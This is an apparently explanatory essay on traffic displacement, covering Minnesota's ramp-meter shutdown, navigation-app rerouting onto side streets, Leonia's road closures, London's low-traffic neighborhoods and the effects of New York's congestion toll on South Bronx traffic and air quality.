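The accounts also omit the outer freeways. During the shutdown, observers reported much more congestion on unmetered freeways just outside the beltway. Both omissions probably make metering look less valuable than it was. When the meters were on, queues at some ramps spilled back into nearby intersections and delayed people who weren't going to the freeway. The accounts leave out this delay and the errands that people postponed because of the meters, which makes metering look more valuable than it was.

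The shutdown may also have been too short for traffic to reach a new user equilibrium. Levinson and Sheikh (2002), in *Traffic Equilibration*, found that traffic volumes changed more from week to week during the shutdown than before it, and that these changes grew as the experiment went on. Drivers were apparently still adjusting, so a permanent shutdown might have produced different results.

### A limit on the wait

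The engineers had predicted that a shutdown would be catastrophic. Levinson writes that when it wasn't, the department could not go back to its old strategy and had no obvious replacement. In December 2000, it turned some meters back on for four hours a day, with faster release rates, and left others off.

Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that under these interim settings, staff saw no queues at the ramps in the study area in September 2001. Freeway speeds were 5% to 10% lower than in 2000, and traffic volume was 5% lower. In the first seven months of 2001, crashes were 15% above their average for the same months of the previous three years. These comparisons are rougher than those from the shutdown because the team took its speeds from pavement detectors instead of its own cars, and it collected the data between September 10 and 28, which included the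 September 11 attacks and their aftermath.

Surveys suggest that the delay had largely moved back to the freeway. Travelers reported spending an average of 20 minutes of their trip on freeways before the shutdown, 22 minutes during it and 24 in the fall of 2001. Their total trip times were 28, 28 and 30 minutes, and the differences were not statistically significant.

People nevertheless preferred the new arrangement. Asked to rate on a ten-point scale how far they agreed that they were satisfied with the meters overall, they gave an average of 5.0 before the shutdown and 6.1 in 2001. Support for turning the meters off permanently fell from 21% to 14%. US DOT's *In Minneapolis-St.Paul, an evaluation of the effectiveness of ramp meters* (2002) attributes this drop to the limits on waiting. Total travel time had not improved, so drivers may have disliked waiting on a ramp more than driving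 slowly.

The department then adopted a permanent rule that nobody should wait more than four minutes at an ordinary ramp or two minutes at a ramp between freeways, and that queues must not back up onto other roads. According to US DOT, in March 2002 the department gave 30% of the meters an automated system that collected detector data every 30 seconds and adjusted the signals to freeway conditions and the length of the ramp queue. The controller now had to keep ramp delay, which the engineers had once left out of their score, within a limit.

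The 5% to 10% loss of speed came from the interim settings, under which hardly anyone waited. The four-minute cap presumably reduces speed less, because it still lets queues form. *Comprehensive Evaluation of New Integrated Freeway Ramp Control Strategy* compared the new system with the old one and with no metering in a detailed traffic simulation, and found that freeways were more efficient under the new system than with no metering. A later report for the Minnesota Department of Transportation also judged the system generally beneficial, but noted that freeway performance had worsened as ramp delays fell.

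Some of that loss came from poor measurement. The system has to estimate how many cars are waiting and release them fast enough to stay within the cap. Minnesota's Local Road Research Board reported that a retuned version performed better largely because it estimated queue sizes more accurately. The department postponed deciding whether to adopt it while researchers tested a different method, based on traffic density.

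## Navigation apps, side streets and the roads around them

Minnesota's ramp-meter engineers decided whose delay to count across a whole freeway system. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze calculate routes for one driver at a time, but enough drivers follow those routes to change traffic on whole networks.

### What the app counts

According to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2022), a navigation app combines the speeds and locations of the phones that run it with past traffic data to estimate the current travel time on each road segment. It then looks for the route with the shortest total time and may suggest a new one if congestion builds up ahead.

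In the first section's notation, the app adds up t(x) along each path. It leaves out the delay the driver causes other drivers (x · t′(x)) and every cost to people who aren't driving. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists some of these costs: noise and pollution on residential streets, wear on roads not designed for through traffic, repair bills, danger outside schools, and traffic jams that block the way to hospitals. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*, which summarizes an article by Macfarlane, adds that the apps often miss local details such as very steep hills.

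The benefit to users is easier to measure. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study by Google researchers, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users whom the app sent on a different route saved an estimated 12.5% of their time. The traffic data came from the pandemic, when roads were emptier, so savings in normal traffic may be larger.

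An app that saves time for each user who switches routes can end up saving no time overall. In the first section's example, a long road never slows down and a short road does. Suppose everyone takes the long road until an app reveals the short one to its users. The first 500 drivers an hour to switch save 10 minutes each, which brings total travel time to its lowest possible level. But the short road is still 10 minutes faster, so more users switch until it is as slow as the long one. By then drivers save no time compared with before the app, and people who live on the short road have 1,000 vehicles an hour going past.

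It may not take many users to reach that point. Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, modeled the I-210 freeway in Pasadena, California, and two parallel main streets. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway even when it was slow. Once about 17% of drivers used an app, travel times on the three routes became equal, as in user equilibrium. Keimer and colleagues add that traffic lights and stop signs make city streets less efficient than a freeway at handling the diverted traffic.

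Diverted drivers can also slow traffic on the road they are trying to leave. Route Fifty (2018) describes a talk in which Alexandre Bayen, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of Keimer's coauthors, presented a simulation of a freeway accident. When 20% of drivers used apps, those drivers queued at the exits, which worsened traffic on the freeway and also congested the side streets.

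### A simulated day in the San Francisco Bay Area

Chan and colleagues simulated a much larger network, with about a million links and 19 million trips in one day. They varied the share of trips that could reroute from zero to 100%. All drivers started on the path that would be fastest on empty roads, and those who could not reroute stayed on it. The others could check for a better path every five minutes, and switched only if it would save more than two minutes and more than 20% of their remaining travel time.

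Even when everyone could reroute, only about 374,000 trips, or 2%, changed route, because most trips met little congestion. Rerouted trips took an average of 35 minutes instead of 51, saving about 100,000 hours a day in total. Total distance driven fell by 0.2% and fuel use by 0.4%.

Much of the traffic moved from highways and main roads to neighborhood streets. Chan and colleagues report that delay on highways fell significantly, but they don't give separate delay figures for highways and local streets. They do show how unevenly the extra traffic fell on the smallest class of road:

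- About 7,000 kilometers of local road received more traffic.
- On three-quarters of that length, the increase was fewer than six vehicles over the whole morning peak.
- On 440 kilometers, traffic exceeded 75% of the road's capacity.
- On 110 of those 440 kilometers, the congestion was new.

The newly congested streets make up less than 2% of the local roads that gained traffic. The worst effects were in San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont, where local roads gained an average of 70 vehicles in the morning peak. An increase of that size might cause no delay on a quiet street and so not register as a cost in the simulation, but residents could still notice it.

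In this model, apps greatly reduce total delay but also shift some costs elsewhere. Both effects are probably too large, because the comparison is with drivers who never avoid a traffic jam, and some people knew the shortcuts before they had smartphones. The simulation matched real traffic best when 60% of trips could reroute, but most of the evidence for that comes from highways. Chan and colleagues compared the simulated traffic volumes with data from about 2,000 highway sensors and only eight corridors in San Jose, so the volumes on local streets are the least certain part of the results.

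### Why models disagree about side streets

Other researchers have found an even larger shift to small roads. In *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017) modeled Los Angeles traffic in which app users take the fastest route, while other drivers know little about side streets and prefer big roads. The paper on this work, *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, reports that wider app use reduced average travel time and total distance driven. But according to a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), it could triple traffic on low-capacity roads, while traffic on high-capacity roads fell by only 10%. Small roads carry so little traffic that a modest share of the traffic from big roads can overwhelm them.

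Yet Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, found the opposite shift. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. As more drivers followed the services, traffic converged on fewer, bigger roads. Between no adoption and full adoption, the share of carbon dioxide emitted on highways and major arteries rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

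The disagreement comes largely from what each model assumes about drivers without an app. In the Los Angeles model, these drivers crowd onto big roads, so an app can only spread them out. In the Italian simulations, they aim for the fastest route but make random errors. These errors scatter them over many streets, and the apps bring them back to the main roads. Cornacchia and colleagues also requested routes based on typical traffic instead of live conditions, so their simulated drivers didn't leave a highway to avoid an accident. Now that so many people use the apps, researchers have little direct evidence of where drivers would go without them.

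The Italian results do resemble the two-road example in one respect. In heavy traffic, emissions fell as the first drivers adopted a service, but in many cases the benefit shrank or disappeared as adoption grew. In Rome, high adoption of Bing Maps raised emissions to as much as 9.1% above their level with no navigation service. TomTom's eco-routing option, which takes fuel use into account, followed much the same pattern.

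Rerouting can even help residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated traffic in the Swiss village of Schattdorf and found that rerouting lowered residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust gas. Without rerouting, levels were highest in a cluster of streets in the southwest of the village. This hotspot largely disappeared when some drivers switched routes. The result comes from a single simulation run, and Schattdorf has several parallel routes, whereas drivers have few alternatives in places where one main road carries all the traffic.

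Adding a health measure to the app's score doesn't help residents if the measure covers only the user. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) computed routes through New York City that reduce a traveler's own exposure to polluted air. These routes tended to use local streets, where the air was cleaner. The calculation assumes that travelers don't affect traffic or pollution, which is reasonable for a few users. If many people drove these routes, their exhaust would pollute those local streets.

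### Routing for other drivers' benefit

Google has also tested routing that takes other drivers into account. *The power of collaboration* (2026), by two Google engineers, Arora and Kreidieh, describes a six-month experiment that the company ran with Bayen and others in 10 US cities. In each city, the team picked about 100 road segments that were often congested. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from these segments if another route took about the same time and used similar kinds of road. On the other days, it gave its usual advice.

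The change affected fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic. So the improvement on the targeted roads did not simply come from slowing the others. The preference for similar kinds of road presumably kept many drivers off residential streets. But the 0.35% gain is an average, so some streets may have become slower. Some may also have become noisier, which the reported outcomes of speed, fuel use and emissions would not show.

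### A town that closed its streets

In January 2018 Leonia, New Jersey, a borough of about 9,200 people near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 residential streets to nonresidents during rush hours. Violators faced a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail. The borough's police chief, Tom Rowe, told WNYC (*New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners*, 2018) that apps such as Waze had been sending thousands of cars a day through the town, which had only 18 officers.

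Officials said congestion eased immediately, according to WABC's *New Jersey town begins issuing $200 tickets to non-local drivers* (2018). But the ban kept out people who had business in the town. A florist told Fox 5 NY (*Leonia's nonresident vehicle ban hurts shops*) that regular customers from neighboring towns had stopped coming because they were afraid of getting a ticket. CBS News reported complaints from commuters in nearby Englewood.

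Jacqueline Rosa, a resident of another nearby town, sued, and the state joined the case. In August 2018 a judge struck down the ordinances. *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018) explains that they affected a state road and that Leonia did not have the required permission from the state transportation department. CBS News reported that the judge also told the town to remove its signs and notify the navigation companies, whose maps still showed the streets as off-limits.

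Leonia passed new ordinances, but the state's transportation commissioner rejected them in 2020, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2022. The court's opinion, *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2022), reports the commissioner's finding that the closures would create more traffic problems and hazards. The commissioner also said that the state's traffic counts did not show that Leonia's rush-hour traffic came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. The town had relied heavily on a study from 1998, long before navigation apps.

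The case is therefore weak evidence about both the apps and the closures. The state's counts cast doubt on the town's explanation. However, the opinion doesn't say when the state took them, and the closures could have changed the traffic. The claim that congestion eased is based on what officials saw inside Leonia. Without counts from the surrounding towns, nobody can tell how much traffic moved there.

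Berkeley found a simpler way to influence the apps. Macfarlane told Communications of the ACM that the city put giant flowerpots in intersections to slow cars down. The lower speeds then appeared in the apps' data, which made the streets less attractive as shortcuts. The flowerpots work somewhat like a toll, but they add travel time instead of charging money, so they raise no revenue, and they slow residents down too.

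### London's low-traffic neighborhoods

London has closed side streets to through traffic on a much larger scale. In a low-traffic neighborhood, the council uses planters, bollards or cameras to stop cars from cutting through, but people can still walk and cycle past. Residents can still drive to their homes, though sometimes by a longer route. According to the University of Westminster's *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London Research Study*, councils introduced 72 of these schemes between March and September 2020, in areas with about 300,000 residents.

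If a council measures traffic only inside a neighborhood, a scheme that appears successful could just be pushing cars onto the surrounding roads. Thomas and Aldred (2023), in *Changes in motor traffic in London's Low Traffic Neighbourhoods and boundary roads*, examined this with council data from 46 schemes in 11 boroughs. They compared daily traffic before and after each scheme at 412 sites inside the neighborhoods and 175 on boundary roads. They also estimated how much traffic each site would have had if it had followed the trend in its part of London.

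| Average vehicles per day | Inside | Boundary roads |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,780 | 11,706 |
| After | 930 | 11,505 |
| Expected from the trend | 1,745 | 11,429 |
| Difference from expected | −815 | +77 |
| Difference as a share of traffic before | −45.8% | +0.7% |
| Median difference from expected | −31.9% | +4.2% |

Traffic inside the neighborhoods clearly fell, though it rose at about a quarter of the internal sites. The number of these sites with more than 1,000 vehicles a day dropped from 241 to 139. Above that level, pedestrians tend to stop using the whole street.

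The average change on boundary roads was small, but traffic at many individual sites rose or fell by much more. Relative to the trend, and leaving out extreme cases, a quarter of the sites lost between 1,000 and 5,000 vehicles a day, and another quarter gained between 1,750 and 4,500. Because the sites vary so much, the average is uncertain by roughly 300 vehicles a day either way, even if they vary independently, so the data are consistent with anything from an average fall of 2% to an average rise of 3%.

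Thomas and Aldred caution that other causes, such as construction near the Olympic site in Newham, may explain some or all of the variation, so a large increase on one road doesn't prove that a scheme caused it. The campaign group Possible obtained the funding for the research but had no influence over its design or analysis. In *Changes in motor traffic inside London's LTNs and on boundary roads*, it summarized the result as "no consistent impact on boundary roads". That summary is accurate, but neither it nor the average rules out the possibility that schemes made some boundary roads much worse and others much better.

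More than a tenth of the traffic may have moved to boundary roads, even though the average increase there was less than a tenth of the average drop on side streets, because both averages depend on where the counters are. Suppose 815 drivers a day give up a shortcut through five side streets and all switch to the same boundary road. Counters on the side streets will show an average drop of 815. If the council has ten counters on boundary roads and only one is on the new route, the average increase there will be 81.5, although every driver has moved. Thomas and Aldred did not calculate a total for the region, partly because it would depend on where councils had placed their counters. They still think it likely that the schemes reduced traffic overall.

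### How traffic disappears

Researchers call such a reduction traffic evaporation. It also happened in the two-road toll example, where half the drivers who left the tolled road stayed home. Thomas and Aldred explain that people may walk instead of driving, shop closer to home, or combine several errands in one trip. They cite an earlier review of cases where cities reduced road space, which found results ranging from almost all the traffic moving elsewhere to almost all of it disappearing.

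Some drivers also travel at a different time. This can reduce traffic at rush hour, but it doesn't change the number of vehicles in a day. The London counts are daily averages, so any missing vehicles must be due to fewer car trips or to routes that the counters didn't cover.

Separate evidence suggests that some residents did drive less. Imperial College London's *Low traffic neighbourhoods in London cut daily driving among residents by 1.3km* describes a study in the borough of Lambeth that used distances driven instead of traffic counts, so cars that moved to an unmonitored road would not look like a reduction. Thomas and Aldred put the decrease at 6.4% of the distance driven per vehicle. This supports evaporation among people who live in the neighborhoods, but not necessarily among commuters who used to drive through them.

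Thomas and Aldred also cite a study of street changes in Barcelona, where traffic fell on the altered streets and rose by an average of only 0.7% on parallel ones, after adjusting for the trend.

As with the toll, traffic counts don't measure how much people valued the trips they gave up. People who keep driving may have to take longer routes, but Thomas and Aldred did not measure trip lengths or journey times.

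### Trends and missing counters

The pandemic made simple before-and-after comparisons especially unreliable. Thomas and Aldred adjusted for it with monthly traffic figures from Transport for London, the city's transport authority:

expected traffic = traffic before × (index after / index before)

The index is set at 100 for March 2019. For Inner London it was 82.0 in November 2020, during pandemic restrictions, and 94.5 a year later. If traffic on a boundary road rose from 10,000 to 11,500 vehicles a day between those months, opponents of a scheme could report a 15% increase, even though traffic across Inner London had risen by about the same proportion.

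Supporters can make the opposite mistake. The index fell from 99.1 in September 2019 to 81.3 in March 2021. If traffic on a road fell from 10,000 vehicles to 8,700 over that period, the road would seem to have improved by 13%, but the trend alone would have reduced traffic to about 8,200. Across all the boundary sites, adjusting for the trend turned an average decrease of 201 vehicles a day into an increase of 77.

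The adjustment is approximate. It divides London into only three zones and relies on counters that tend to be on larger roads, so it is probably more accurate for boundary roads than for side streets.

The counts can also miss congestion. Most came from rubber tubes across the road, which can miscount very slow traffic. Councils usually placed the tubes away from junctions where cars were likely to queue, which makes the counts more accurate but may miss the places with the worst delay. As on the Minnesota freeways, a jammed road can carry fewer cars than a free-flowing one, so a lower count doesn't always mean less congestion.

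Some schemes are missing from the data. Redbridge and Wandsworth removed theirs before anyone could evaluate them, and Ealing, which later removed most of its schemes, published graphs instead of usable tables. If councils were more likely to remove schemes that caused trouble on nearby roads, the remaining data would make the policy look better than it was. But councils may have removed schemes just because they were unpopular.

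The results also depend on which counts are included. When Thomas and Aldred left out nonstandard counts, such as those covering only five days of the week, the average increase on boundary roads rose from 0.7% to 2.4%, and the median from 4.2% to 6.7%. Leaving out Enfield, where a contractor had collected some data incorrectly, changed the results little.

A later study led by the University of Westminster had a stronger design. For three years, the researchers followed five new schemes and five similar areas without one, measuring traffic volumes, congestion on boundary roads and local car journey times. They concluded in one paper that low-traffic neighborhoods reduce road injuries. In another, they found that removing through traffic from minor roads also reduces danger at their junctions with major roads, where one might have expected the schemes to move it.

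## New York's congestion toll and the roads outside it

While London's councils used barriers and cameras to keep through traffic off residential streets, New York charges drivers to enter a whole district. The toll began on January 5, 2025, and covers Manhattan from 60th Street to its southern tip. According to Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, a car with an electronic toll tag pays $9 a day at peak times, which are 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. The overnight rate is 75% lower. Trucks and buses pay between $14.40 and $21.60, depending on size. Two highways along the edges of the zone, the FDR Drive and the West Side Highway, remain free for drivers who don't turn off into the streets between them.

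*Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11%, or about 74,000 vehicles a day. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and spends the revenue on public transit, can measure this drop with its toll readers, but the readers can't show whether the missing drivers took the subway, stayed home or drove around the zone.

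Theory is also ambiguous about traffic outside the zone. The toll should reduce traffic on a bridge into the zone, because drivers use the bridge to get there, but add some to a highway around it, because drivers can use the highway to avoid the zone. Cook and colleagues cite a pre-launch survey in which nine in ten economists expected much less congestion inside the zone, but most were unsure whether traffic would rise just outside it.

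### The forecast for the South Bronx

Some drivers cross Manhattan only to get between New Jersey and Long Island. *The MTA Must Fix Its Defective Assessment of Congestion Pricing*, an opinion article in Gotham Gazette, explains that a toll would lead some of them to go around, north through the Bronx or south across Staten Island.

In August 2022 the MTA published an environmental assessment that modeled traffic under seven combinations of toll rates, credits and exemptions. Streetsblog NYC's *Whatever Model You Use, Congestion Pricing is Good for the Region* (2022) reports that driving in the model fell by as much as 9% inside the zone and barely changed elsewhere. But in all seven scenarios, slightly more trucks used the Cross Bronx Expressway. South Bronx Unite's *Congestion Pricing in the South Bronx* notes that the assessment named the South Bronx as one of the areas where diversions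 "would be most pronounced". Three highways surround the neighborhood, and one in five of its school-aged children has asthma.

The toll's designers published a forecast of displacement before acting, which Minnesota's ramp-meter engineers had not done. The MTA and its partners also set aside $100 million over five years to compensate 13 communities, including $23.9 million for Hunts Point and Mott Haven in the South Bronx. The largest item there is $15 million to replace diesel refrigeration units on trucks at a produce market. South Bronx Unite objects that truck owners don't have to take part, and that a similar earlier program replaced only 68 units in four years. The group adds that only five of the area's roughly 34 schools will get new air filters.

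Not everyone believed the forecast. The Gotham Gazette article, which supports the toll, argued that the MTA had greatly exaggerated the diversions.

### Speeds inside the zone

Cook and colleagues at Google, Stanford and Yale measured the toll's effect with aggregated Google Maps data. Average speed in the zone during weekday peak hours rose 18%, from 8.2 miles per hour in the four months before the toll to 9.7 in the two months after it began. But traffic also sped up after January 5 in the centers of the other cities they examined, which had no new toll.

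To separate the toll's effect from such trends, the team built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore that moved in step with New York before the toll. It predicts what New York's traffic speed would have been without the toll, and the gap between that prediction and the actual speed is the estimated effect. The estimate was 15% in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, and is 11% in the latest, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*.

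The gains came mostly in the afternoon and early evening, when the zone's streets are slowest. In the first version, weekday speeds between 1 and 7 p.m. rose by more than 20%, while early-morning speeds hardly changed.

### Sorting roads by where their traffic was going

For roads outside the zone, Cook and colleagues needed a way to tell which ones the toll was likely to affect. They used a measure called co-occurrence:

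co-occurrence of a road = trips on the road that also entered the zone / all trips on the road

They calculated co-occurrence for each short stretch of road from trips between September and November 2024, before the toll, and then kept it fixed. If half the cars on a road were bound for the zone, its co-occurrence is 50%. A toll that removes 10% of all trips to the zone would remove 5% of that road's traffic if nobody else changes their habits.

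Speeds rose more on roads with higher co-occurrence. On roads with a co-occurrence of 80% to 100%, such as the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, they rose by 16%, about as much as in the zone itself. The gain shrank with each step down in co-occurrence, to 4% on roads where fewer than a fifth of trips had been bound for the zone. One would expect this pattern if many people gave up driving into Manhattan, because drivers use the zone and the roads with high co-occurrence on the same trip.

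The measure is less useful for finding displacement. Roads with a low co-occurrence can include both highways that drivers might use to avoid Manhattan and suburban streets unrelated to the toll, and the 4% gain is an average over both. If diverted trucks slowed one expressway in the Bronx, the average could still show a gain because of improvements on hundreds of other roads.

The change in speed also depended on road type. Highways sped up even where co-occurrence was low, but main streets and local roads did not, including those where about half the traffic had been heading for the zone. People living on those streets probably noticed little change in speed. According to Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs*, a revised version of the paper found "no evidence of offsetting slowdowns on different road types" and concluded that the toll had reduced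 traffic overall.

### A contrary estimate

Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, reached a different conclusion using the city's traffic recorders. The paper compares streets inside the zone with Manhattan streets between about 60th and 110th Street, and estimates that the toll cut hourly traffic inside the zone by 42%. It also reports that traffic on bridges over the East River rose by 25%, which Prajapati interprets as drivers switching routes.

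The main problem is that diverted traffic could go onto the comparison streets. Suppose an inside street and an outside street each carry 1,000 vehicles, and the toll moves 100 vehicles from the inside street to the outside one. The inside street now has 900 and the outside street 1,100, so the comparison shows a drop of about 200, twice the real one. Even this error can't easily explain a figure of 42%. To produce that figure if traffic inside fell by 11%, as the number of vehicles entering did, traffic just north of the zone would have had to rise by about half.

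The bridge figure simply compares traffic before and after the toll, without a control group. Prajapati also acknowledges that drivers who take the bridges from Brooklyn into the zone pay the toll, so they would not be avoiding it by driving there. Cook and colleagues found that mid-afternoon speeds on the Williamsburg and Queensboro bridges rose by more than half.

### Why removing a few cars can matter so much

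A gain of 11% in speed from an 11% drop in entering vehicles may look like a matter of simple proportion, but it isn't. The effect of removing a car depends on how crowded the road already is. The first section's delay formula shows this for a road that takes 10 minutes when empty:

| Traffic as a share of capacity | Minutes before | Minutes with 10% fewer vehicles | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
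| 50% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.3% |
| 100% | 11.5 | 11.0 | 4.5% |
| 200% | 34.0 | 25.7 | 24% |

Cook and colleagues estimated a curve of this kind for six of the main entrances to the zone. Their version relates speed to density, the number of vehicles per mile of road. Below a critical density, cars travel at full speed, and above it, each added car slows the others more and more. The team could not observe density directly, so they inferred it from the number of Google Maps trips.

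At 3 p.m., average speeds doubled in the Lincoln Tunnel and did not change on the Manhattan Bridge. Density fell by a similar amount in the Holland Tunnel and on the Queensboro Bridge, but the speed gain on the bridge was more than 5 miles per hour larger because the bridge had been operating on a steeper part of its speed-density curve.

Moving cars from a jammed road to an emptier one can reduce total delay, as in the first section's example. But if the diverted cars reach a road that is close to jamming, a few of them can add as much delay there as they removed from the road they left. That kind of harm will show up in speed data, but extra trucks on an uncrowded street will barely show up at all.

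### Drivers who pay and drivers who don't

Most of the time savings went to people who never pay the toll. The team's later slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, give daily figures for private cars, using data up to June 2025 and valuing an hour of travel time at $40.

| | Trips that pay the toll | Trips that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips per day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
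| Hours saved per day | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Average time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Value to drivers, net of tolls | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

Drivers bound for the zone pay an average of $7.90 to save less than three minutes (calculated here from the other figures), which is worthwhile only if they value their time at $169 an hour or more. Other drivers get a slightly faster trip without paying the toll. The abstract of Cook and colleagues' revised paper, which has the same title as the first version, estimates the total gain to drivers at $14.3 million a week or more, excluding any benefit from the toll revenue.

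This is the opposite of displacement. If the MTA had judged the toll only by its effect on the drivers who pay, it would have recorded a loss and missed nearly nine-tenths of the time saved.

However, the largest part of the benefit is also the least certain. In the first version, trips entirely outside the zone became about 1% faster, which the team could not distinguish from no change. The slides cover more months and leave out groups of trips with no statistically significant effect. But they still rely on predicting New York's traffic from that of five other cities, and an error of a few seconds per trip would change the total a great deal.

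### Did traffic move to the Bronx?

The first version did include one warning sign, in the Bronx. Average speed on roads there fell by 2.5% relative to the prediction. Trips that started in the Bronx and ended outside the zone slowed by 3.7%, while trips from the Bronx into the zone became 4.5% faster.

Cook and colleagues found no significant slowdown on any one type of road in the Bronx, and suggested that part of the decline in average speed came from drivers using highways less and local streets more. A small shift is enough to lower the average. Suppose drivers cover half their miles on highways at 40 miles per hour and half on local streets at 15. If just under 3% of all miles move from highways to local streets, average speed falls by 2.5%, though no road has become slower. Such a shift would still hurt Bronx residents, who were worried about more traffic on local streets.

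The finding did not hold in the later slides, which cover six months of tolling instead of two and report that road speeds rose in every area shown, including the Bronx. The abstract of the latest version mentions only gains outside the zone. Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing is Cutting Traffic Jams in New York and New Jersey* (2025) describes an analysis of Waze data by the Regional Plan Association, a planning group, that also found less traffic in the Bronx.

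The first estimate covered January and February, so the early slowdown may have come from a winter disturbance that the control cities didn't share. Alternatively, the toll may have caused the slowdown, which then faded as drivers adjusted. Drivers in Minnesota were still adjusting weeks after the state turned off its ramp meters.

These speed data can't directly test the official forecast, which concerned trucks, because Cook and colleagues can't tell one type of vehicle from another. Charles Komanoff, a longtime supporter of the toll, examined speeds from Uber trips on streets in Mott Haven and Port Morris, two South Bronx neighborhoods, and found no significant change (*Data Show South Bronx Isn't Seeing Increased Traffic From Congestion Pricing*, 2025). He took this as proof that traffic had not increased, but steady speeds prove that only where streets are crowded enough for extra vehicles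 to slow traffic.

Counts at the MTA's bridges and tunnels are better evidence, and both sides have used them. *Data Show Fewer Trucks in the So. Bronx After Congestion Pricing* (Komanoff, 2025) compares the first eight months of 2024 and 2025. South Bronx Unite counted all vehicles and found that traffic rose in 2025 at eight of ten crossings and fell at the other two, both tunnels that serve the toll zone. On the Robert F. Kennedy Bridge, which connects the Bronx with Manhattan and Queens, the toll plazas recorded 360,000 more crossings than the year before.

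Both accounts can be true, since car traffic can rise while truck traffic falls. The increase on the Kennedy Bridge is about 1,000 vehicles a day, a little over 1% of the number that stopped entering the zone. Some drivers could be going around Manhattan, or driving could be growing across the region, with the toll holding it down only at the entrances to the zone. South Bronx Unite acknowledges that the counts alone can't show that the toll is the cause.

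### Three studies of the air

The MTA's forecast mattered to residents mainly because of exhaust. Researchers have mostly studied PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometers across that can travel deep into the lungs. Three studies each got a different result outside the toll zone.

The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) covers a full year of tolling. The department placed monitors along six highways, including the Cross Bronx and the Major Deegan in the Bronx. For the second study, researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere worked with South Bronx Unite and used a sensor network that the group has run since 2023. Smart Cities Dive describes the third study, which Cornell University researchers published in December 2025.

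| Study | Period with the toll | What the researchers compared | PM2.5 outside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Health Department | 12 months | Measured levels with a projection that used a control highway | No significant change due to the toll |
| Columbia and South Bronx Unite | 12 months | 2025 levels with 2024 levels in the South Bronx | Up 0.22 micrograms per cubic meter |
| Cornell, as reported by Smart Cities Dive | 6 months | Measured levels with a projection | Down 1.07 in the five boroughs and 0.70 in the region |

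The Health Department's control was a site on the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens. The department chose it because it is busy but has no parallel route, so drivers avoiding the toll would have little reason to switch to or from it. The environmental assessment had also predicted no change there. Using this site avoids the flaw in comparing the zone with the streets next to it. But because it was the only control, if construction or a new business had changed the air beside the Van Wyck, that would have skewed the results for all the other highways.

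The department measured four pollutants at each site, and none rose significantly because of the toll. The one unfavorable result it noted was beside the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway, where one pollutant did not improve as much as the control site suggested it should. Six sites and four pollutants make 24 comparisons, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

The Columbia study used the 19 sensors that had complete data from before and after the toll began. Four sensors near expressways showed significant increases in air pollution, one as large as 1.29 micrograms per cubic meter. Two showed significant decreases, and 13 showed no significant change. Howard and Bensimon report in *South Bronx study shows slight increase in air pollution post-congestion pricing* that the average rise was 2% and that MTA officials disputed the study. Alexander De Jesus, who led the study, told Liebman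 for a Spectrum News NY1 report of the same title that the researchers had accounted for weather, time of day and season.

Those adjustments don't remove region-wide changes from year to year, such as smoke from distant wildfires. The Health Department found that particle levels in summer 2025 were slightly higher than in previous summers at some federal monitoring sites far from Manhattan, in Connecticut and eastern Long Island. A rise of 0.22 in the South Bronx could be part of the same trend. South Bronx Unite's claim that the air got worse is therefore better supported than the claim that the toll made it worse.

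### Instruments and interests

The instruments also differ. The Health Department used monitors that collect particles and measure their mass, the same kind that federal regulators use. *Measuring Spatial and Temporal PM2.5 Variations in Sacramento, California, Communities* explains that regulatory instruments typically cost $20,000 or more and need regular calibration, which limits how many a city can install. Community sensors are less accurate but cheaper, so a neighborhood can have dozens of them. Exhaust thins out within a few hundred meters of a road, so a single good monitor can miss the pollution at a busy junction half a mile away.

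Komanoff (2026), in *Congestion Pricing Was Never About Air Quality*, points out that the department does have a monitor in a community garden next to the Major Deegan Expressway and Bruckner Boulevard, where people had feared the diverted trucks would go. But the four increases in the Columbia study were all near expressways too, so a single monitor can't rule them out.

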